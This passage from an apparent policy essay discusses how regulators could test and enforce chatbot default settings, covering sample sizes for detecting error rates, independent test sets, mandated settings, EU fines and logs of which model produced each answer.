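n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If one setting gets 3% of dose questions wrong and the other 1%, a test needs about 760 questions per setting to detect the difference. If the rates are 0.3% and 0.1%, it needs about 7,800 per setting, and an expert may have to grade every answer. Shen and colleagues had two clinicians rate 474 replies, so the larger test would be expensive, though the cost would be small for a company that spends billions on computing.

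Companies could still choose questions that their product handles well, or test it at the maximum effort setting and release it at a lower one. They could also report an average that hides the results for people in distress. The rule would therefore need to require independent questions that the company can't train on, and the tests should cover the product as an ordinary free user receives it, with its router and classifiers running. Small companies could use a shared test set and report fewer results.

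For the default model and reasoning effort, this looks like the best of the four. A regulator doesn't have to know which setting is best, and the rule doesn't go out of date when a new model arrives. It also produces the error rates that disclosure and competition depend on. But no country has tried it on chatbot defaults, and companies might treat it as paperwork, writing a justification for whatever they had already decided.

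#### Mandated settings

A law that fixes the setting itself gives the most certain protection when it can describe the setting without naming a technology. A rule that children can't spend money without a parent's approval will make sense whatever model is running. So will a rule that an AI agent must ask before it makes a payment, although the prompt protects only people who read it.

"High reasoning effort" would be a poor legal requirement because the company decides what "high" means. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened ChatGPT's Standard thinking time without changing the label. A law could instead set a maximum error rate, which would in effect require companies to test their models and meet a pass mark. Officials would then have to decide how many wrong answers are acceptable on each subject and revise those limits as models improved.

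Article 29 of the Digital Fairness Act, which Sibony and colleagues highlight, would help with the more obvious tricks by banning any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the act's digital rules. If the American overdraft rule had included such a clause, regulators could have challenged the banks' sales tactics directly. The clause would protect only the act's own requirements, so it would not cover AI defaults unless lawmakers added a requirement about them.

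#### Fines and records

All four designs need penalties large enough to matter to a company. The Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and the AI Act's transparency rules allow fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 6% is €1.2 billion. If secretly using a cheaper model saved that company €300 million a year, the largest fine would outweigh the saving only if the company had more than a 25% chance of receiving it that year.

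The real chance could be much lower, because outsiders can rarely detect a switch that the developer makes on its own system. Inspectors would need a record of which model wrote each answer, at what effort level, and why the system chose that model. Companies already hold much of this information for billing, so requiring them to keep it for a few years should cost them little if the log leaves out the conversation itself.
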